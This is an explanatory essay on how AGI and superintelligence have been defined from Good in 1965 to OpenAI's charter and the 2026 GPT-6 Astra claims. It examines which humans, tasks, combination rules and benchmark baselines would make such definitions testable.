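# Can AGI Be Defined by a Test, and Is Superintelligence Easier to Verify?

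## What do "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, and what would make either testable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a machine that outperforms every human at all, or essentially all, of them. In September 2026, two executives announced that AGI was here. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, he cited OpenAI's pace of progress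 over four years and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train the model.

Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition of AGI or a test that Astra had passed. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed this out a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, made the same complaint more sharply in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, where he called Huang's post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Brockman's other remarks did not supply a definition or test either. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to trade press quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An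 Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". By that standard, whether AGI has arrived depends on where most people set the threshold, and he offered no survey showing where they do.

Both men had been more definite earlier in 2026. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, meaning an AI agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Anyone could check whether an app reached that valuation, but the standard is a poor guide to whether a machine matches people across most tasks, because almost everyone would fail it and a machine with one lucrative talent might pass. Brockman put himself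 "70 to 80% there", meaning on the way to a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, but he gave no scale for measuring the percentage.

### The wordings, from 1965 to 2018

Both ideas are much older than the companies now using them, and early writers worded their definitions to suit particular arguments. The first was the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument therefore requires a machine that surpasses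 the best living machine designers, not just a typical person. Good's definition is broader than the argument needs, because it requires superiority in all intellectual activities rather than only in machine design.

Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence" in print, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about a future arms race. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. Matching a human would be enough, because a general who can replace a soldier or an analyst with a machine already has the advantage that worried Gubrud.

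The paper drew little notice, and the term caught on only after others arrived at it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of essays, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains the term's appeal in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. After successes such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks, and they wanted a name for the older, broader ambition. When the book appeared in 2007, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin stressed breadth. They described systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and "the ability to solve a variety of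 complex problems in a variety of contexts". The same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Both definitions describe a direction for research without mentioning human beings or setting a point at which the research has succeeded.

OpenAI's 2018 charter again defined AGI by comparison with humans, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition based on paid work suits the charter, which is concerned with who gains from AGI and commits OpenAI to making it benefit everyone.

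"Superintelligence" descends more directly from Good. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The later definition no longer mentions the best human brains, but it still requires a wide lead over humans.

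### What a testable threshold needs

An operational definition states a procedure and a result by which anyone could decide whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927. He also claimed that a concept means nothing beyond the operations used to measure it, but the procedure can be useful even if we reject that claim. For example, people may disagree about what "able to drive" means, but a British driving examiner can decide whether a candidate passes after about 40 minutes on public roads. The candidate must make no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. Two people with opposite ideas of good driving can agree on who passed. They can also agree that someone who passed is unsafe on a motorway at night, because a definition can be fully operational and still pick out the wrong thing.

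In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised Alan Turing for setting aside the question of what intelligence is and proposing, in 1950, to ask whether a person in conversation could tell a machine from a human. A little later in the interview, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing".

For a threshold that compares machines with people, a definition has to settle five matters.

- The comparison group: the humans whose performance sets the bar, such as typical adults, trained experts or the best person alive.
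- The task set: the tasks on which machine and humans compete.
- The combination rule: how results on many tasks become one verdict. It could be an average, a minimum score on every task, or a required share of passes.
- The test conditions: the time, money, tools, help and number of attempts that each side gets.
- The margin: how far ahead the machine must be, or how close behind it may fall, and how sure the testers must be of the gap.

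The driving test needs no comparison group because the examiner applies a fixed list of faults. AGI has no such list, and "human level" is part of the idea, so somebody has to specify which humans. The founding definitions compare on the five choices as follows:

| Wording | Comparison group | Task set | Combination rule | Test conditions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any person, "however clever" | intellectual activities | all | none given | "far surpass" |
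| Gubrud, 1997 | "the human brain" | industrial and military operations | "essentially any phase" | none given | "rival or surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | fields of thought and social skill | "practically every" | none given | "much smarter" |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | none given | complex problems | "a variety" | "autonomous self-control" | none given |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "humans" | economically valuable work | "most" | "highly autonomous" | "outperform" |
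| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans" | "domains of interest" | "virtually all" | none given | "greatly exceeds" |

The column for test conditions is almost empty because only two of the six wordings require autonomy and none limits time, cost or attempts. Good's wording is the most complete in the other four columns, although it doesn't quantify "far".

OpenAI's charter definition deserves a closer look, because it is the one that reporters quoted most often when Astra appeared.

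The charter describes the comparison group only as "humans". A machine can outperform the average adult at tax law and still be useless to a tax lawyer. Because the sentence is about work, "humans" most naturally means the people who do each job for a living. But this is an inference, and it doesn't settle whether the machine must outperform an average practitioner or an excellent one.

"Economically valuable work" narrows the set of tasks without listing them, and it includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming. Yet common definitions of AGI have moved away from the physical world, as Mitchell told Scientific American, towards what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A system confined to a screen might meet those definitions but not the charter's. The phrase also needs a date, because automating a task makes it a smaller part of economically valuable work.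 Once software translates documents for almost nothing, for example, translators' wages fall.

"Most" is a combination rule that requires a certain share of passes, presumably more than half, but it is unclear what the share is measured in. Suppose that office tasks make up 45 per cent of the distinct tasks in an economy and 60 per cent of its wages, and that a machine beats people at all of them and at nothing else. The machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if work is counted by wages, but not if it is counted by tasks.

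Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* interprets "highly autonomous" as a requirement that the system can work without a person directing every action. This limits human help but sets no limits on time, spending or retries. Such conditions can decide a result. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark, depending on whether the testers let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

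The charter requires a machine to "outperform" humans, which rules out a tie but doesn't specify how large the margin must be, or whether the machine must do better work or do the same work faster or more cheaply. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. Astra therefore outperforms him at those tasks if speed counts, but may not if only quality counts.

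So the charter partly specifies four of the five choices and barely specifies the comparison group. This is defensible, because a charter states a purpose, and a list of tasks fixed in 2018 would have predated anybody knowing what language models could do. But a statement of purpose can't also serve as evidence that the company has achieved it. OpenAI was more careful than its president. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* notes that the official documents on Astra describe capabilities and risks and do not formally declare AGI.

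### Three different complaints

People who doubt that AGI is testable may have any of three objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

One difficulty is that the concept of AGI is vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. When a term is vague, people can agree on every fact and still disagree on whether it applies. The researchers whom Musser interviewed come close to this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, withholds the word because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet to learn.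 The two could accept all the same test scores and still disagree. To settle the question, they would have to agree on what the word is for or stipulate a line, as legislators do when they set adulthood at eighteen. People use stipulated lines even though they are somewhat arbitrary, and Goertzel calls the human level itself "an arbitrary point".

A second objection is that even if the concept is clear, nobody can measure it well. Most readers immediately understand Good's definition, a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, but no one has ever assembled those people or those activities for a contest. In Scientific American, Mitchell describes a further weakness of existing tests. A human who does well on a bar exam can usually do much of the other work lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may have trained on similar questions, in which case its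 score is weak evidence about the rest of the job. Better tests would help with this, but a sharper definition of AGI would not.

The deepest objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so there is no one scale on which a machine could reach the human level. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that some abilities can come at the expense of others, as when the same traits that make young children fast, flexible learners also make them bad at planning. The main evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a common factor called *g*. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes that interpretation and sees IQ tests as reflecting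 what a culture currently values and teaches.

The dispute over *g* matters less for machines than it seems to, because the pattern holds among humans but need not hold in a system built differently. A calculator can do arithmetic without being able to hold a conversation, and current AI models often have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. If Gopnik is right, any single "intelligence score" for such a system depends on how the scorer weights the tasks, and so does when that score passes a human's. Her point is a weaker objection to a definition that requires success on each task separately, because a machine that beat every person at every task would score higher under any weighting, whether or not intelligence is one thing.

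## Which humans should a machine be compared with?

A machine that beat every person at every task would be at human level or better, whichever people a tester picked. For any lower bar, the tester must choose whom to compare the machine with, because people's abilities vary too much for one level to represent everyone. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, also cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. Everyone in those two samples was good enough to enter the field, so the spread across all adults is presumably wider.

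AI companies mostly don't specify which humans their definitions of AGI refer to. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's charter with the wordings of Microsoft, "human performance at all tasks", and Google DeepMind, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Each of these could refer to the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average over all humanity. Some discussions of AGI even seem to compare the machine with a whole group of people. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, concludes that there is no "human level".

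Whether current AI counts as AGI already depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026 when GPT-5.3 was new, Benjamin Todd observed that AI models could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which very few people could do. But the same models were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

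### From the typical adult to the top expert

The lowest standard in common use is the typical adult. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces it to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The word "typically" limits the tasks as well as the people. Most adults can follow the plot of a film or plan a journey, but few can draft a patent, so a machine could meet this definition without any professional skill. Morris and colleagues complain that the wording still leaves open "which people?".

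*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others, compares machines with a well-educated adult, a somewhat higher bar than the typical adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities and treats a score of 100 per cent as the human level. Todd reports that GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with results near the human level in reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in memory and vision. Schooling improves mathematics much more than face recognition, so replacing "typical" with "well-educated" raises the bar for some abilities but barely changes it for others.

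Todd prefers to compare machines with skilled workers. He argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who have specialised in the job. On this view, a machine that writes better legal advice than the average adult has shown little, since the average adult has never tried to write any. OpenAI's charter sets the same standard if it is read as comparing machines with practitioners.

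The most demanding comparison is with the best experts. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level and can also acquire new skills. The AI Futures group, which forecasts AI progress, has a similar milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A standard this high is hard to separate from superintelligence, because a machine that matches the best person at everything needs only a small improvement to beat everyone. AI Futures separates the two by requiring, in Todd's summary, that superintelligence lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

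### The Levels of AGI scheme

Morris and colleagues avoid choosing one standard by naming several and rating each system against them. They rate both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. To be rated general, a system must reach the stated level of performance on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

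| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
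| 5, Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles from Competent upwards refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A rating for English writing, for instance, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a machine could reach a high percentile in Finnish by knowing a few hundred words, because almost nobody speaks any Finnish.

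Restricting the comparison to people skilled at each task makes the general levels far more demanding than their percentiles suggest. A Competent AGI would have to draft contracts as well as the median contract lawyer, translate Finnish as well as the median Finnish translator, and match the median skilled person at most other cognitive work. No individual human could do all of this.

Deciding who counts as skilled is also difficult. In chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at a rating of about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. A program rated 1500 is near the median among people who play regularly, but well above it among everyone who knows how the pieces move. Morris and colleagues use the wrong comparison group when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are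 better than most people could draw. Their scheme calls for a comparison with people who can draw well, which most people can't, so the rating needs evidence about illustrators that the paper doesn't give.

Percentiles also rank people without showing how far apart they are. If a million people can program, 10,000 of them program better than a machine at the 99th percentile, and their lead over it might be tiny or huge.

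In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 update renamed the fourth level, originally "Virtuoso", but didn't change the ratings. Todd cites the update as evidence that AI had still not passed the Emerging level, but the updated text still dates its assessment to September 2023, so it isn't evidence about the models of 2025, let alone GPT-6 Astra.

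The scheme is more useful for showing how far apart other people's definitions are. Morris and colleagues place the 2023 argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that language models were already AGI at the Emerging level. Legg's definition best fits Competent. They match OpenAI's charter with Exceptional, the 99th percentile, which is a strict reading of "outperform humans". If the charter only requires a machine to beat the median practitioner, it belongs two levels lower, at Competent. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be using standards that range from an unskilled human to the top 1 per cent of specialists.

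### How many people are average at everything?

Suppose a definition of AGI requires a score at or above the adult median in each of ten abilities. Half of all adults would pass on any one ability, but the share who would pass on all ten depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

If ten abilities are independent, being strong in one doesn't make a person any more or less likely to be strong in another. With a one-in-two chance of being strong in each, the chance of being strong in all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

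Real abilities tend to be positively correlated, which is the pattern behind *g*. A simple model of this gives every ability a normal distribution (a bell curve) and any two abilities a correlation of 0.5. The chance of passing on all ten then rises to 1 in 11. For *n* abilities, it is 1/(*n* + 1).

Each ability score can be treated as the sum of two parts with the same spread, a general part *G* that all of a person's scores share and a specific part *S* that belongs to one ability alone. Half the variation in each score comes from the shared part, which produces a correlation of 0.5. Scores are measured from the average, so the median is zero. A person passes on the first ability if *S*₁ + *G* is at least zero, that is, if *S*₁ is at least −*G*. Passing on all ten means that −*G* is no larger than any of the ten specific parts. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −*G* behaves like an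 eleventh specific part, drawn independently from the same curve. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of passing on all ten is 1 in 11.

Under fairly generous assumptions, about 91 per cent of people would fail a test of "median at everything". More would fail if the list of abilities were longer. With 100 abilities and the same correlation, only 1 person in 101 would pass. Even if the abilities were perfectly correlated, half of humanity would fail, because half of people are below the median on any ability.

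Many more people would meet a looser combination rule. By the same reasoning, −*G* is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order, so the number of abilities on which a person passes is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten. About 18 per cent of people pass on at least nine, and about 45 per cent on at least six. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, chosen because it makes the answer exact, and the true correlations vary from one pair of abilities to another. But no plausible correlation would make most people at least average at everything.

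### Should the definition let most people in?

Many critics of demanding definitions argue that a definition most people fail must be describing something other than general intelligence, because people are the one example of it that everybody accepts. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that no human has the type of intelligence it calls "full" AGI, and that only a large collection of top experts, somehow combined, would have it.

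The critics also worry that commentators quietly switch standards. Commentators introduce AGI as the point at which machines match people, then declare it far away because no machine has matched Einstein, although nearly all people fall short of Einstein too. Readers who hear only the conclusion may think machines are much weaker than they are. The critics would define AGI by the abilities of an ordinary person and reserve "superintelligence" for machines that match or surpass the best people.

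The usual reply is that AGI matters because of what it could do, not because it resembles a person. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range than humans will remain a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the workforce and might speed up scientific research, including research on AI. To have effects that large, it has to do research as well as researchers do. A machine with the skills of a median adult would pass the critics' test but change little in research laboratories. People have also been reading for years that AGI could transform the economy or escape human control, so they will take an announcement of AGI to mean a machine that could do those things.

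I. J. Good's intelligence-explosion argument needed a high bar for the same reason. The reply gives a good reason to care about high thresholds, but a weaker one for calling them "human-level", because that term will still suggest a likeness to people.

One compromise is to compare the machine with a person who has had suitable training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but most could learn to play passably in a month, and the ability to pick up new skills is much of what makes people generally intelligent. The machine would have to do each task as well as the median adult could after a fixed period of instruction, and it could have the same instruction if it needed it. Ordinary people could meet this standard, which would still require useful work. But its difficulty depends on the length of the training. A month is enough for working a till but far too short for surgery, and nobody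 has measured how well the median adult would do after a proper course in each of several hundred occupations.

### How testers measure the humans

Whichever group a definition names, someone has to recruit and test members of that group. Their scores provide a human baseline, and any claim that a machine has reached or passed human level is only as reliable as that baseline.

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, AI systems passed the human score on one language benchmark after another. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores on these natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks came from. It focused mainly on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks, and humans ranked eighth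 on the overall leaderboard.

On nearly all the tasks, the systems answered the full test set while the humans answered only a sample, often 100 questions, which for one reading task was about 3 per cent of the total. A baseline from 100 questions is imprecise even if everything else goes well. If people get 90 per cent right, the margin of error is around six points either way, which is more than many of the gaps on the leaderboard.

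The human baselines came mostly from crowd workers, who are paid by the piece for small online tasks. One reading-comprehension baseline came from 2,257 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while workers on some of the other tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay helps explain why machines were so far ahead on the reading test. Workers paid that little have good reason to skim, but nobody has rerun the test with better pay to confirm that this affected the results.

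Human scores were also calculated in different ways. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers gave each question to several people and scored the majority answer, which is usually more accurate than a typical group member's answer. For a task about word meanings, they averaged individual scores instead. The "human" row in the SuperGLUE table therefore shows group performance for some tasks and individual performance for others. In an early version of SQuAD, another reading benchmark, the testers scored one worker's answer against other workers' answers, so anyone who chose a different but acceptable phrase lost marks.

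Some of the official answers were also wrong. A question about what changes an object's motion listed "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. Such errors lower a careful human's score, but a system trained on similar data may score higher by learning patterns in the errors or in the question writers' habits. Researchers have found systems that could often tell whether a conclusion followed from a premise without seeing the premise, because words such as "not" were clues to the answer.

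Declerck and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance had no adequate basis. They add that the same flaws prevent anyone from showing that humans were still ahead. Today's models are far stronger than the ones tested, but that doesn't fix the flaws in the human baselines. In a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from more recent work and reached a similar conclusion.

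Most of the remedies are ordinary good practice in experimental psychology. Testers should give people and machines the same questions, train and pay the people properly, and report who they were. Declerck and colleagues also want benchmark makers to publish each person's answers separately. With those, anyone could work out the score of the median participant or the best one, and a reader who prefers a different comparison group could apply it without running the study again. (The best of a small sample is still a poor guide to the best person alive.)

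*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to disclose any differences between the human and machine tests, and to explain why if they have no human baseline. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard as a whole and found noticeable differences.

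The comparison also depends on which tools the human has. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with algebra software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans should have tools, possibly including AI, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids, since that is what the self-driving car would replace.

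### How long machines take to cross the human range

If machines went from beginner to champion level in a few months, the choice of comparison group would hardly affect when AGI arrived. But if that took decades, two people using different groups could agree on all the evidence and still date AGI's arrival decades apart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small. Their brains are almost identical compared with the brain of a mouse, let alone with other possible minds, even though we think of the two as opposite ends of a scale. If so, a machine that had improved from the level of a mouse to that of a village idiot would need only a small further improvement to reach Einstein's.

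AI Impacts tested this idea against the record of particular tasks. It estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, from beginner level in 1957 to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. The 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source for it. Counting Deep Blue's 1997 match win against the world champion as the end would shorten the estimate by nine years, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher overall standard. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range, ending with AlphaGo in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a video game of military strategy.

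Draughts programs took about 38 years to cross the range of human skill, from Arthur Samuel's program of 1956 to Chinook in 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* notes that Chinook took the title after six draws with Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, so although it was close to the best player's level in 1994, nobody can show that it was better.

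Image recognition went much faster. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and in a popular contest programs had to name the object in each one, with five guesses allowed. Programs went from untrained to trained human level in three years, between 2012 and 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) acknowledges how little evidence is behind these human levels. The untrained level is the median score of five people (the researchers and some friends), who scored between 74 and 89 per cent with no time limit. The trained level is the score of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent on 1,500 images. The program that reached an error rate of 4.5 per cent in 2015 had therefore overtaken one person. Hardly anyone labels images competitively, so nobody knows how much better a talented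 and determined human might do.

Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines programs that detect a disease of the retina. A 1996 algorithm performed slightly worse than eye specialists overall, and in late 2016 one from Google performed about as well as eight of them. Johnson puts the interval at about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart. By either figure, machines spent at least a decade within or just below the range of qualified specialists, and that range is only a small part of the range of all adults.

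These records are evidence against a narrow human range, at least when the range is measured by the work needed to cross it. They leave unexplained how such similar brains can perform so differently, a puzzle that Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out. AI Impacts suggests that the differences arise because people carry different loads of slightly harmful mutations. Breaking a random part will usually make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a part will improve it. Similarly, large differences between people may be very weak evidence of how hard it is to raise a machine from one human level to the next. AI Impacts concludes only that human variation alone can't show how fast AI will progress, and notes that its best-documented examples are board games.

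*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts people and language models on one scale of ability. It estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks the leading models passed average adults in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach top performers in October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. On those figures, choosing experts instead of average adults moves the date by about three years, and choosing top performers moves it by about five, whereas the equivalent choice in chess moved it by half a century.

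Five years may still be a long time to a government or an investor, and the estimates are uncertain. Their makers warn that data on human performance are sparse. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an earlier project, had the same problem. On some tasks, researchers had compared machines only with experts, so the project's data couldn't show when the machines had passed everyone else. Using a single scale also assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines, but some benchmarks exist precisely because that isn't true.

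Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise in AI accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks across different operating systems, from about 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent, within six points of the human score. The human score must then be about 72 per cent, so the people in the baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks. If a definition of AGI required near-perfect results, these people would not meet it either.

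The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that AGI becomes a vaguer target as it gets nearer. In 1990 it didn't matter whether the term meant a typical adult or a top expert, because no machine was a general match for either. The choice of definition matters once machines enter the range of human ability, and continues to matter until they exceed the top of it. The crossing time, from entering that range to exceeding it, therefore also measures how long the argument over definitions will last.

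However, machines don't enter the human range on every task at once. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, from graduate-level science questions to competition mathematics. They find that people keep decisive advantages in staying reliable over long projects, solving genuinely new problems, learning from few examples and knowing the limits of their own knowledge. If a machine is better than the best expert at a task, or worse than nearly everybody, the result is the same whichever humans it is compared with. The choice of humans matters only for the tasks in between, so if a system's abilities are very uneven, the overall result may depend far more on which tasks the tester includes.

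## Which tasks count, and how should the results be combined?

Anyone who tests a machine with very uneven abilities has to decide which tasks count, and definitions of AGI use several overlapping sets of tasks. Brockman had computer work in mind, Google DeepMind meant cognitive tasks in general, and Microsoft meant all tasks. OpenAI's charter covers economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do unpaid, such as raising their own children.

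### How one machine can pass and fail

An imaginary economy has 100 equally important paid tasks. Forty are computer tasks that take less than a day, such as drafting a contract, and 15 are longer computer projects, such as keeping a firm's accounts for a year. Ten need thought but no computer, such as calming a frightened patient, and the other 35 are physical. A machine does the 40 short computer tasks as well as a skilled person but can't do any of the rest.

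| Task set | Tasks in the set | Share the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Short computer tasks | 40 | 100% |
| Anything done at a computer | 55 | 73% |
| Cognitive tasks | 65 | 62% |
| All paid work, including physical tasks | 100 | 40% |

If AGI requires doing "most" tasks, meaning more than half, this machine is AGI under the first three task sets but not the fourth. If AGI requires doing every task, the machine is AGI only under the first set.

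Many of the benchmarks that companies quote consist almost entirely of short computer tasks, though no company defines AGI by such tasks alone. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, regards high scores on benchmarks made up of fixed science, mathematics and programming questions as optimisation for narrow tasks, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the Wall Street Journal. He thinks real AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain and be capable of original thought.

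The table also makes the word "cognitive" look more precise than it is. Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical tasks separate cleanly, and many ordinary jobs combine the two. A plumber tracing a leak reasons from sounds, stains and the feel of a pipe, and couldn't collect most of that evidence without hands. If 20 of the 35 physical tasks need enough judgement to count as cognitive too, the share of cognitive tasks the machine can do falls from 62 to 47 per cent, which is less than half.

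Hassabis has defined AGI by cognitive tasks, but he doesn't think a machine can master them without understanding the physical world. In June 2026 he doubted that models improving themselves through text and code alone would lead to AGI, as AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports. If he is right, a good test of cognitive ability needs some physical problems, even for a machine without a body.

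A definition must also specify whether the machine has to do the tasks already or only be able to learn them. Hardly anyone can both perform surgery and draft patents, for example, but many people could have trained for either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classifies existing definitions by this distinction and by the range of tasks.

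Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he still found them unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Someone who judged models only by their current abilities might call them AGI on the same evidence.

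### Generality relative to a distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker says how often each task comes up. Under his definition, anyone claiming AGI must specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and tools.

The system then has to meet nine conditions. The main one, breadth, requires the system to reach a set score on a task drawn at random from the distribution with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the tolerated failure rate. The other eight cover abilities such as learning a new task from limited practice, combining two known tasks, and judging its own chances of success.

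To prove that AGI is relative in this sense, Majumdar takes one task that a system does well and another that it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. The system then passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. The proof is valid, and it shows that the choice of distribution can change the verdict. But nobody would test generality with a single task, and the proof doesn't show that the verdict would change among the distributions people might seriously propose.

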